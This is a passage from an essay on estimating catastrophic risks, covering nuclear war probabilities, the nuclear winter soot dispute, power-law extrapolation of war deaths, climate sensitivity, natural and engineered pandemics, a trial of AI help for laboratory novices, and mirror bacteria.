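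### The chance of a nuclear war

The United States used two nuclear weapons against Japan in August 1945, and no country has used one in war in the 81 years since. As with extinction, a record this short rules out only annual probabilities above about 3.6%. Laplace's rule again gives about 1.2% for the coming year if the count starts after 1945. Including 1945, as one year with nuclear use out of 82, doubles the estimate to 2 in 84, or 2.4%. Both figures cover any use, including that of a single small weapon.

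The absence of war between great powers since 1945 is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, compared this period with the pattern of wars between states since 1823. He calculated in 2018 that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to differ statistically from the earlier pattern.

Near misses seem to offer more data. Tegmark (2015), in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, an essay arguing for much smaller arsenals, attributes past close calls to computer malfunctions, power failures, faulty intelligence, navigation errors, a bomber crash and an exploding satellite. He thinks two Soviet officers may have prevented a global war. Vasili Arkhipov opposed firing a nuclear torpedo from a submarine during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and Stanislav Petrov decided in 1983 not to pass on an alarm that American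 missiles were on their way. (A computer in Petrov's place, Tegmark remarks, would have followed protocol.)

To turn such incidents into a probability, an analyst multiplies how often they happen by the chance that one of them escalates:

P(war in a year) = near misses per year × P(war given a near miss)

If historians agreed on 30 near misses since 1945, none of which led to war, the 95% upper limit on the probability of escalation would be about 9.5% per incident. Thirty incidents in 81 years is 0.37 a year, and multiplying that by 9.5% gives an annual limit of 3.5%, almost exactly the limit implied by 81 years without nuclear war. With 300 near misses, the limit per incident would fall to about 1%, but incidents would be ten times as frequent, so the annual limit would hardly change. Counting near misses therefore adds nothing to the estimate unless someone can separately judge how close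 each one came to war.

That judgement is difficult. Petrov distrusted the alarm partly because it showed only a handful of missiles, and his superiors might have distrusted it for the same reason. His case could mean that he alone prevented a war, or that others could have stopped it if he hadn't. Governments also keep some incidents secret, and the known ones cluster in a few crises, so they aren't independent trials. The Cuban crisis alone matters a great deal. Kennedy's lower figure of one in three was a guess, though few people were better placed to make one. If it was right, that crisis contributed an average of 0.4% a year to the risk over the whole 81 years.

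A more systematic approach is to ask many informed people the same precise question. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear specialists and 41 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts) for the probability that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median was 5% among the specialists and 1% among the superforecasters, or about 0.24% and 0.05% a year. A sample of the American public gave 10%.

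Estimates varied widely around the medians. The middle half of the specialists' estimates ranged from 1% to 18.5%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' from 0.15% to 2.3%. Pessimists cited conflicts involving nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the weakening of arms control. Optimists cited deterrence and the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945, and some thought that killing 10 million people would take an extensive attack on major cities.

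The specialists also said how particular events before 2030 would change their forecasts. A deliberate nuclear attack would quadruple the median specialist's estimate, and a launch by a country that wrongly believed it was under attack would triple it. An accidental explosion, in which a weapon went off without orders, would leave it unchanged. This is another reason not to add up near misses of different kinds, because a crashed bomber and a false alarm don't indicate the same risk of war.

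Nobody can score these forecasts before 2045, and earlier surveys give little reason to trust them. In 2005, the median estimate among 79 specialists was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. None occurred, but this is weak evidence that they overestimated the risk, since their estimate implied an 80% chance of no attack. Williams and colleagues had few participants from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. They also discarded at least one answer from 50 of the 151 participants, mostly because the forecasts contradicted one another.

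The most important caveat for extinction risk is that the 5% covers any nuclear catastrophe that kills 10 million people by 2045, not just an all-out war. If such a catastrophe occurred, the specialists typically gave a 20% to 25% chance that a conflict between Russia and NATO would be the cause. That implies a probability of about 1% for a Russia-NATO war that kills 10 million people by 2045, and such a war could use far less than the full arsenals.

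### From burning cities to famine

The blasts themselves would kill a small part of humanity. Estimates of billions of deaths depend on smoke from the fires cooling the climate, an effect researchers have called nuclear winter since the 1980s. Heat from the explosions ignites buildings over several square kilometres. If there is enough fuel and little wind, the fires merge into a firestorm, whose rising air draws in wind from all sides. Soot from the fire absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises further. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the rain, stays for years, spreads around the world and dims the sunlight below. The land cools, rainfall declines, growing seasons shorten and harvests fail.

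Lili Xia of Rutgers University and colleagues followed this sequence from the soot to the food supply in 2022, using models of the climate, four major crops and ocean fisheries. These are some of their scenarios:

| War | Weapons | Soot reaching the stratosphere | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
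| India and Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 million tonnes | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| India and Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the smallest war, average cropland temperatures fall by up to 1.5 °C and global calories from crops by 7%. In the largest, temperatures fall by up to 14.8 °C and calories by around 90%.

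The last column counts the people who would starve if international food trade stopped, people ate half of the grain now fed to livestock, and each country gave as many of its people as possible 1,911 kilocalories a day, leaving nothing for the rest. Under the most generous assumptions, in which people eat all of that grain, households waste nothing and food is shared equally worldwide, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. The number who starve in the same simulated climate can therefore be zero or 2.5 billion, depending on how people respond. Xia and colleagues left out hardier crops and emergency foods that need little light, which could save lives. They also left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and stronger ultraviolet radiation, which could kill more people.

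The simulated wars may be unrealistically large. India and Pakistan together had about 350 warheads in early 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, so they couldn't fight the 500-weapon war today. They could fire 250 weapons, though many of theirs have yields well below 100 kilotons. For a war between major powers, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress requested, proposes a baseline of 2,000 warheads. Its committee thought countries were more likely to use around half of their arsenals than all of them.

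### The dispute over soot

The most public disagreement is about the smallest war in the table. *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills et al., 2014) found that it would bring the coldest average surface temperatures in 1,000 years and destroy 20% to 50% of the ozone over populated areas. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner et al., 2018), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, simulated the same war and found no nuclear winter.

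The two groups used the same climate model. Mills and colleagues placed 5 million tonnes of soot directly between about 9 and 13.5 km above the ground, without simulating the fires. From there, sunlight lifted most of it into the stratosphere. Reisner and colleagues simulated an explosion and the resulting fire. They obtained 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but the vast majority stayed below about 12 km, where rain and snow could remove it. When they instead started with 5 million tonnes at the height Mills and colleagues used, they got roughly the same cooling as earlier studies. The two groups therefore disagree almost entirely about how high the smoke rises.

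How high the smoke rises depends on how much fuel there is. The usual threshold for a firestorm is 4 grams of fuel per square centimetre, according to *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020). Reisner and colleagues modelled a suburb of Atlanta, for which they had good data. Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers, and colleagues calculated that the suburb had 0.91 grams per square centimetre across the whole simulated area and only 0.14 in the zone that a Hiroshima-sized fire would burn. They also objected that the simulation covered only 40 minutes, while the wartime fires in Hiroshima and Hamburg lasted hours. Their other objection was that the simulation's dry, stable air ruled out the storm clouds that large fires create. Such clouds carried smoke from the 2017 wildfires in British Columbia into the stratosphere.

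Reisner and colleagues expected weaker fires because Indian and Pakistani cities consist largely of concrete, which may smother a fire when buildings collapse, and because Nagasaki burned without a firestorm. In 2019 they replied to Robock with new simulations using 4 and 72 grams of fuel, and maintained that the effects on climate would be smaller than his group had predicted.

A third team, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, came close to reproducing both results. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) combines a model of individual smoke plumes with a global climate model. According to ZME Science, the team found that fires in dense urban areas would cool the world by 1 to 1.5 °C, while fires in suburbs would have little or no effect. The Los Alamos result therefore looks more like a result for lightly built targets than a worst case. The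 Livermore study doesn't prove Mills and colleagues right, because they assumed the height of the soot and nobody has measured how fires would burn in dense modern cities.

*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross 2025) attributes the disagreement over cooling to where scientists work. University and civilian scientists have mostly predicted severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories, which benefit from an assertive nuclear policy, have mostly doubted it. The pattern is real, but scientists at Livermore, also a weapons laboratory, found substantial cooling from fires in dense cities. The arguments about fuel and smoke still have to be judged on their merits, whoever makes them.

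The National Academies' committee ran no models and largely avoided taking sides. It traced the chain of events from the choice of targets to the effects on society. Uncertainty accumulates at each link, and the committee found it greatest in the fires and their emissions and in how people behave before and after a war. It recommended that several groups run their models on the same inputs, as climate scientists do for global warming. It didn't examine radioactive fallout, which Congress had left out of its task.

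*COMBUST* (2025) supplies some of the missing data by estimating the combustible mass of buildings across the contiguous United States, and Ross expects a United Nations panel to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war. New research on the consequences often relies on the disputed inputs. For example, *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) starts from earlier simulations with 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot. Such work can estimate the soot's effects, but it isn't independent evidence that the soot would reach the stratosphere.

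The dispute over a war with 100 small weapons matters less to extinction risk than its prominence suggests, because even the pessimistic estimates leave more than nine in ten people with food. The relevant case is a war that produces 150 million tonnes of soot, which Reisner and colleagues didn't simulate. If their finding that little soot rises above the rain also held for that war, it would be far less deadly, but hotter and wider fires might lift more soot.

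### Why billions of deaths need not mean extinction

In the largest war that Xia and colleagues simulated, 5.3 billion of 6.7 billion people would be without food, and about 1.4 billion could still eat. For fewer than 5,000 people to survive, something else would have to reduce that remainder by a factor of about 270,000.

Famine alone is unlikely to cause human extinction because, as people die, the remaining food can feed a larger share of the survivors. A tenth of the world's normal food production could still support hundreds of millions of people. Famine could kill everyone only if production fell to almost nothing everywhere and stayed there, but the simulated effects vary widely by region and peak in the first few years. Australian wheat does fairly well even in the worst scenario, and New Zealand suffers less than most countries.

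These results do not prove that humanity would survive. Mass displacement, disease, further fighting and the loss of industry could kill many people who have enough food in the simulations, and no model includes all of these effects. Survivors might also fail to rebuild, which would be an existential catastrophe without extinction.

Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 over the next century. If the panel's medians held steady, the chance of a nuclear catastrophe over the century would be 5% to 22%, and the chance of one between Russia and NATO would be perhaps 1% to 5%. If only a nuclear war between Russia and NATO could destroy humanity's future, between 1 in 50 and 1 in 10 such wars would have to do so to match Ord's figure. That rate is conceivable for permanent collapse, but it seems high for extinction.

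Other estimates are much too low. One critic of Ord puts the annual extinction risk from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion, partly by assuming that the chance of extinction would be one in a million if food ran short. No model of post-war society is reliable enough to rule out a much higher chance. If there is just a 1% chance that the real figure is 1 in 1,000, the average rises to about 11 in a million, which multiplies the whole estimate by 11.

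### Extrapolating from the death tolls of past wars

Statisticians have tried to estimate the chance of a war that kills everyone by extrapolating from past wars instead of modelling the consequences. The method resembles the extrapolation from terrorist attacks, but it starts with much larger events.

Clauset used battle deaths in 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. A power law usually fits only the larger events, so the first step is to find the threshold above which it fits best, here about 7,000 deaths. The second step is to estimate how quickly wars become rarer above that threshold. If n wars exceed the threshold m, and xᵢ is the number of deaths in each, the exponent that makes the data most probable is

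α = 1 + n / Σ ln(xᵢ / m)

Clauset obtained 1.53, with a standard error of 0.07. Among wars above the threshold, the share with at least x deaths is then

P(at least x deaths) = (x / m)^−(α − 1) = (x / 7,000)^−0.53

Each tenfold increase in deaths therefore makes a war only 3.4 times rarer. Assuming a new war about every two years, Clauset estimated a median wait of about 1,300 years for one with a billion battle deaths, with a range from about 400 to over 11,000 years. That death toll would be 60 times that of the Second World War.

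Extending the same line to 8 billion deaths gives a 1.7% chance per century. Moving the exponent by one standard error in either direction changes the result to 0.65% or 4.5%. But the formula also gives a 0.5% chance per century of a war with 80 billion battle deaths, about ten times the number of people alive, because a power law has no upper limit to reflect the size of the population.

Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb addressed this problem in their work on 2,000 years of armed conflict. They converted each death toll y into a new quantity that is free to grow without limit:

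φ(y) = L − H × ln[(H − y) / (H − L)]

H is the world's population and L is the smallest toll in the analysis. For ordinary wars, φ(y) is close to y, but it goes to infinity as y approaches H. They fitted the tail to the converted numbers and then converted the results back. They estimated that the average toll of large wars is considerably higher than the recorded average, because a short record tends to miss the rarest and worst events. They also found no trend in the time between large wars.

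Their method doesn't make the extinction estimate reliable. Applying the conversion to Clauset's exponent reduces the 1.7% to about 0.4% for a war that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. For a war that leaves nobody alive, the probability is exactly zero, because the conversion maps that toll to infinity. Both results follow from the choice of a logarithm and reflect nothing about how the last survivors of a war would live or die.

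The choice of data matters even more. Fitting a power law to the 33 deadliest years between 1400 and 2000, measured by the share of humanity killed in conflict, gives an annual extinction risk of about 1.7 in 10 billion, a million times lower than the figure from Clauset's war data. Frequency falls faster with severity among the worst years than among the moderately bad ones, so a fit that gives the worst years more weight produces a steeper line.

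Past wars show that the next one could be much worse than any so far, so it is a mistake to treat 1939–1945 as an upper limit. None of them caused a nuclear winter, so we can't learn from them how one would end. The power law could overestimate extinction risk because isolated people are hard to kill, or underestimate it because the weapons have changed.

### Climate sensitivity and its upper tail

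Global warming differs from nuclear war in that the event is already under way, so the uncertainty concerns how far it will go and what it will do. How far it goes depends on emissions and on climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. If S is the sensitivity and C the concentration in parts per million, the long-run warming above the pre-industrial level of about 280 is

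Warming = S × log₂(C / 280)

In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a best estimate of 3 °C for climate sensitivity, with a likely range (a probability of at least two in three) of 2.5 to 4 °C and a 90% range of 2 to 5 °C. A sensitivity above 5 °C therefore has a probability of perhaps one in twenty.

The upper tail is longer than the lower one because of feedbacks. Doubling carbon dioxide would by itself warm the Earth by about 1.2 °C. Warming then adds water vapour, melts ice and changes clouds, which causes more warming. If these feedbacks return a fraction f of any warming as further warming, the total is

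S = 1.2 / (1 − f)

If f is 0.6, the sensitivity is 3 °C. Lowering f to 0.4 reduces the sensitivity to 2 °C, but raising f to 0.8 increases it to 6 °C. Even if scientists are equally likely to have overestimated and underestimated the feedbacks, warming could exceed their estimate by much more than it could fall short of it.

The outlook for emissions is less alarming than it once was. In November 2025 the United Nations Environment Programme projected 2.8 °C of warming this century under current policies, and 2.3 to 2.5 °C if countries fully met their pledges. For a similar emissions path, the IPCC's 90% range for warming by the end of the century is 2.1 to 3.5 °C. The range for its highest path, which now looks unlikely, is 3.3 to 5.7 °C.

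More extreme warming requires either far higher emissions or a process that the usual ranges leave out. One candidate is the breakup of the low clouds that shade subtropical oceans. In a 2019 model by Tapio Schneider and colleagues, this happens at about 1,300 parts per million of carbon dioxide and adds 8 °C. If each doubling of carbon dioxide causes 3 °C of warming, that concentration would cause 6.6 °C by itself, for a total of nearly 15 °C. The concentration is now around 425 parts per million and rises by about 3 a year, so at the present rate it would reach the threshold in almost three centuries. Schneider and colleagues stressed that large uncertainties remain.

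### The "Climate Endgame" debate

Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that researchers have dangerously neglected the worst outcomes, including human extinction, though they didn't claim that extinction is likely. Studies concentrate on warming of 2 °C or less, although the chance of greater warming is far from negligible, and they tend to examine one kind of damage at a time. The paper proposed studying how famine, extreme weather, conflict and disease might combine, and how failures might spread from one country or system to another.

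Ord considered direct extinction from climate change very unlikely, as did the philosopher William MacAskill. Ord found no convincing mechanism that could kill everyone. Burning fossil fuels doesn't appear to be enough to set off a runaway greenhouse effect that boils the oceans. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that warming of 11 to 12 °C would, at least at times, make the places where most people now live hot and humid enough to kill even healthy people resting in the shade. That would be a worse disaster than any in history, but people could still live in cooler regions, and the warming would take many decades or longer, giving them time to move. The Earth also warmed by 5 °C or more about 56 million years ago without a mass extinction of mammals.

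The two positions are compatible. Kemp and colleagues are right that a few pages of reasoning about habitable land can't establish a risk of one in a billion. The lack of research is a reason to distrust a very precise low estimate, but it isn't evidence of danger. Without a mechanism that would kill the last few thousand people in Canada, Siberia and New Zealand, the direct extinction risk this century should stay far below the risk of mass death.

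The indirect risk is harder to dismiss. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from climate change over the next century at 1 in 1,000, the same as for nuclear war, and climate change might also make other catastrophes more likely. In 2019, Katharine Mach and colleagues asked 11 experts on climate and conflict how likely climate change was to substantially increase the risk of armed conflict. Their average estimates were 13% for 2 °C of warming and 26% for 4 °C. These estimates cover only conflict within countries, however, and a civil war over water or farmland is very different from a nuclear war.

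If climate change raised the probability of nuclear war by a fifth, and the extinction risk from nuclear war were otherwise 1 in 100,000 this century, climate change would add 1 in 500,000. A list of hazards should count that contribution only once. Forecasters who estimate the chance of nuclear war presumably already allow for wars that begin over drought or migration, so counting those wars again under climate change would inflate the total.

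Warming could also make it harder to recover from another catastrophe. It lasts for many centuries, so the survivors of a war or pandemic might have to rebuild with less productive farmland. In 2013, Baum and colleagues described a more abrupt scenario, in which countries are cooling the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere and a catastrophe stops them. Temperatures would then rise sharply within years, when the survivors were least able to cope. Both possibilities matter more for existential catastrophe than for extinction, and there is no credible estimate yet of how likely either is.

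### Ranking by expected deaths and by extinction risk

Daniel Bressler estimated in 2021 that heat and other direct effects of temperature would cause 83 million excess deaths by 2100 if the world warmed by 4.1 °C, and 9 million if warming were limited to 2.4 °C. A technology with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8.2 billion people has an expected toll of 8.2 million deaths, about a tenth of the first figure and slightly less than the second. Climate change could therefore have a higher expected toll than that technology while posing almost no direct risk of extinction.

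Nuclear war can differ from such a technology in the same way. If there were, for illustration, a 1% chance this century of a war that starves 5 billion people, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that such a war left no survivors, the expected toll would be about 50 million deaths, nearly all from wars that humanity survives. The extinction risk would be 1 in 100,000. Nuclear war would then be six times as serious as the technology by expected deaths this century, but the technology would be a hundred times as serious by extinction risk.

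## Natural and engineered pandemics

Natural pandemics, like climate change, rank much higher by expected deaths than by extinction risk. Smallpox killed perhaps 500 million people in the twentieth century, more than all of that century's wars, but never came close to causing human extinction. Engineered pandemics are harder to rank. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' and experts' estimates of the probability of human extinction by 2100 differed by a factor of about six for a natural disease and by a factor of 100 for an engineered one.

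### How often disease ends a species

Smith, Acevedo-Whitehouse and Pedersen reported in 2009 that infectious disease had contributed to 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. *Wildlife Mortality Investigation and Disease Research* describes a similar count from the 2004 Red List of threatened species, which linked 25 of 724 extinctions since 1900 to disease, and warns that few of the cases were well documented.

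The true share could be higher. MacPhee and Greenwood (2013), in *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction*, concluded that biologists may have underestimated the role of disease. *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* explains that its effects are hard to recognise when other pressures act at the same time. According to *One Health, emerging infectious diseases and wildlife*, researchers first published a definitive case of extinction by infection in 1996. A Polynesian tree snail had already lost all its other populations when a parasitic infection killed the last one.

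If species died out at the highest fossil rate for mammals and disease caused 3.7% of those extinctions, a typical species would have roughly a 1 in 150,000 chance per century of dying out from disease. Hunting and habitat loss dominate recent extinctions, so disease's share may have been larger in the past. Even if disease had caused every extinction, the risk would be only 1 in 5,600 per century.

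The 1918 influenza killed 1% to 5% of humanity, and the Black Death killed over a quarter of Europeans. Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that epidemics after European contact killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) cite an even higher loss of 98% among the Western Abenaki of north-eastern North America.

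A pandemic that killed 98% of people worldwide would still leave 164 million. Three such pandemics in a row would leave about 66,000, and it would take a fourth to bring the number below 5,000.

### Isolation, immunity and the limits on lethality

People live on every continent and on thousands of islands, so a disease has to reach many separate populations to threaten the species. *Historical Mammal Extinction on Christmas Island (Indian Ocean)* (Wyatt, Gilbert and colleagues, 2008) linked the loss of two native rat species about a century earlier to an introduced disease. Both lived only on that island, which covers 135 square kilometres, so a disease introduced there once could wipe them out.

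Isolation protects people less than it used to. Even before air travel was common, the 1918 influenza reached almost every human community. But a disease can reach every community without infecting every person. Chickenpox and one of the herpes viruses infect more than 95% of some populations, and if a new disease infected 95% of people worldwide, about 400 million would escape it.

People also differ in their genes and past infections, so some of those infected usually survive. This protection is weakest when a disease is new to a whole population, or when several arrive together, as happened in the Americas. Isolated populations are more vulnerable when a disease reaches them, because they have no acquired immunity to diseases they have never encountered. A few diseases, such as rabies, kill almost everyone who goes untreated.

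Evolution tends to work against the deadliest diseases. A pathogen that kills quickly gives its host less time to infect others, so milder strains often spread further. This trade-off is weaker for a pathogen that can live in other species, because it doesn't depend on the host it is killing. The fungus behind many amphibian declines infects hundreds of species and can survive the loss of any one of them. Rabies persists in dogs and bats, but it rarely passes from one person to another, so it has never caused a human pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that each worst-case property exists in some disease, but no known disease combines them all.

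### What changes when people design the pathogen

That observation is reassuring about natural pandemics because natural selection favours pathogens that spread, and extreme lethality seldom helps them do so. But someone designing a weapon might want a pathogen that both spreads easily and kills most of the people it infects, so the absence of that combination in nature is weak evidence of how likely it is in future. The Soviet weapons programme worked on agents more dangerous than their natural forms, and scientists with peaceful aims have published experiments that made viruses more transmissible or more lethal.

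The record of natural pandemics is still partly relevant to engineered ones. An engineered pathogen would also have to reach remote populations and get past quarantine, and it would keep evolving after its release, perhaps towards a milder form.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie count 18 cases in which states used or may have used biological weapons between 1915 and 2000. The worst outbreak in their data killed an estimated 30,000 people. Of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, only the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States caused any deaths, killing five people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any state had tried to build a weapon capable of ending humanity, which would also threaten its own population. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons to cause human extinction but lacked the ability. Extinction therefore seems to require either a rare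 motive combined with a rare capability, or an accident far worse than any so far. If biotechnology makes the capability common, the main remaining protection will be that few people have the motive.

### Three ways to estimate the risk

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the extinction risk from engineered pathogens in three ways, and described the results as first guesses.

In an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 2% from an engineered pandemic and 0.05% from a natural one.

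The second estimate started from a risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which put the annual chance that an accident in American research on dangerous pathogens would start a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied the result by four to cover other countries, which gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year. They then assumed that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would end humanity or permanently destroy civilisation.

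The third method fits a power law to past attacks and wars, so it has all the weaknesses of extrapolating from war deaths to extinction. It also assumes that one in ten attacks killing more than 5 billion people would eventually lead to extinction.

| Method | Annual risk | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, engineered pandemics | – | 2% (by 2100) |
| Research accidents and misuse | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 |
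| Power law, terrorism | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 7,100 |
| Power law, warfare | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 20,000 |

The survey's 2% is the highest estimate, 12,500 times the lowest. Most of that gap is between the survey and the calculated risks, since 2% is about 140 times the largest of them.

None of the three deserves much confidence. The survey didn't correct for who chose to answer, and its figure for natural pandemics, 1 in 2,000 by 2100, looks too high because it is about three times the rate at which typical mammal species go extinct from all causes. The calculated figures may be too low, because they rest on the assumption that the future will resemble the past and so leave out the main worry, better and cheaper biotechnology. The research estimate also depends entirely on the 1 in 10,000, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie call "somewhat arbitrary". If the true figure were 1 in 100, the estimate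 would be a hundred times higher.

The choice of method also determines whether reducing the risk appears cost-effective. Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion on health systems over a century to cut the extinction risk by a hundredth. With future benefits discounted at 5% a year, each year of life saved would cost $1,300 to $52,000 based on the survey, but at least $330,000 based on the research method. Rich countries often accept costs of up to $100,000 per year of life saved by medical treatment.

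### Extinction given an engineered pandemic

The 2022 tournament allows a better look at that arbitrary factor, because the same people forecast both pandemics and extinction. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, used their forecasts to calculate how likely extinction would be if a genetically engineered pandemic killed more than 1% of humanity:

P(extinction given pandemic) = annual extinction risk / annual pandemic risk

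He assumed that nobody can yet engineer a pathogen capable of causing extinction, that this will become possible around 2037 or 2038, and that the risk will then stay constant until 2100. The result is 0.00016% / 0.08%, or 0.2%, for superforecasters and 0.02286% / 0.58%, or 3.9%, for the experts. The experts thus expect engineered pandemics about 7 times as often and think each one is about 20 times as likely to cause extinction. The second difference contributes more to the disagreement.

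Clancy's assumptions probably make the experts' conditional figure too low. A constant 0.58% a year adds up to a 31% chance of an engineered pandemic between 2037 and 2100. The experts' own forecasts, after his adjustments, imply about 15% by 2100, because they expected most of the danger before 2050. Dividing their forecasts directly avoids this problem and allows a comparison with natural disease:

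| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic kills over 1% of humanity | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
| Engineered pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| Extinction given an engineered pandemic | 0.25% | 9.8% | 39 |
| Natural pandemic kills over 1% of humanity | 3.62% | 8.14% | 2.2 |
| Natural pathogen causes extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 5.6 |
| Extinction given a natural pandemic | 0.05% | 0.12% | 2.5 |

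On this calculation, nearly all of the disagreement between superforecasters and experts is about how deadly an engineered pandemic would be. Superforecasters think an engineered pandemic is about 5 times as likely as a natural one to cause human extinction, while experts put the figure at about 80.

These are ratios of medians, so they may not match any one person's beliefs. Only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity. The superforecasters' opinion was also not very stable. Before the tournament, their median estimate of the risk of extinction by an engineered pathogen was 0.1%, ten times their final answer.

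The experts gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill at least 10% of humanity, and a 1% chance that it would kill practically everyone. These figures imply that an engineered pandemic that killed at least 10% of humanity would have a one in four chance of killing practically everyone. That is hard to believe of accidents or of weapons meant for limited use, given how many people survived even the epidemics in the Americas. A chance that high makes more sense if the experts expected such a pandemic to come from someone trying to cause extinction, or if they didn't check one answer against the other.

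The superforecasters' 0.01% needs a defence too. Someone who gave the experts' 1% just a 1 in 100 chance of being the better estimate would have to double it. Holding to 0.01% therefore means being more than 99% sure that the specialists are wrong about a technology that is changing quickly. (Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics is higher than either, but it covers existential catastrophe over a full century.)

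### A trial of AI help for laboratory novices

One argument for expecting more engineered pandemics is that AI could give laboratory skills to people who lack them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this argument in a randomised trial. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that stand in for work with viruses. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

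On the main measure, completing the three core tasks, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

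So few people completed the core tasks that the main result can't rule out a sizeable effect from AI. If AI had doubled the odds of completion, a trial like this would still have missed the effect about 64% of the time. But the result counts against the largest effects people expected. Experts and superforecasters had predicted completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without.

The models are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case. Newer models or better training in how to use them might help more. The trial also left out obtaining materials and combining the separate steps into a whole project, both of which would make success harder with or without AI.

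Even a clear result from the trial would bear on only part of the extinction risk. If novices account for a tenth of the chance of an engineered pandemic, and AI multiplies their contribution by 2.6, the top of the range, the total chance would rise by 16%. AI help for trained biologists could matter more, but the trial didn't include any trained biologists. The trial also has no bearing on whether a pandemic would kill everyone, which is what superforecasters and experts disagree about most.

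### The warning about mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are the clearest example of a biological danger that might escape the usual limits on natural disease. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would do the reverse. No mirror bacteria exist, and they couldn't evolve from existing life, but scientists might eventually build them.

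In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror life, and judged the capability to be at least a decade away (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Some of them had hoped to create mirror organisms themselves. Adamala had worked towards mirror cells before she changed her mind, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. The warning is more credible because these scientists were arguing against their own research plans.

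The immune system recognises microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so it might fail to recognise mirror bacteria. Viruses and other natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also fail to control mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues couldn't rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

All three protections against natural pandemics would then be weaker. Differences in immunity would help less if everyone's immune system had trouble recognizing the bacteria. Isolation would help less if the bacteria spread through soil, water and wildlife. And killing hosts would do little to limit the spread of bacteria that could live without them. Damage to crops and ecosystems could also threaten people who were never infected.

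Each step is uncertain. Mirror bacteria would find fewer nutrients they could use, which might stop them from spreading. The Russian-language site kz24.news, in *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (2026), reports that British scientific advisers thought the bacteria's reversed structure might also make it harder for them to infect normal cells. Nobody can observe how mirror bacteria behave without creating them, though researchers can test how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules.

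Adamala and colleagues gave no probability, so their warning can't be ranked against estimates for asteroids or nuclear war. Their recommendation doesn't require a precise figure, because they expect mirror bacteria to offer few benefits that scientists couldn't obtain in other ways. If those benefits were worth 1,000 lives, an extinction risk above 1 in 8 million would outweigh them. The specific biological mechanism is a reason to take a risk of that size seriously, but not to call extinction likely.

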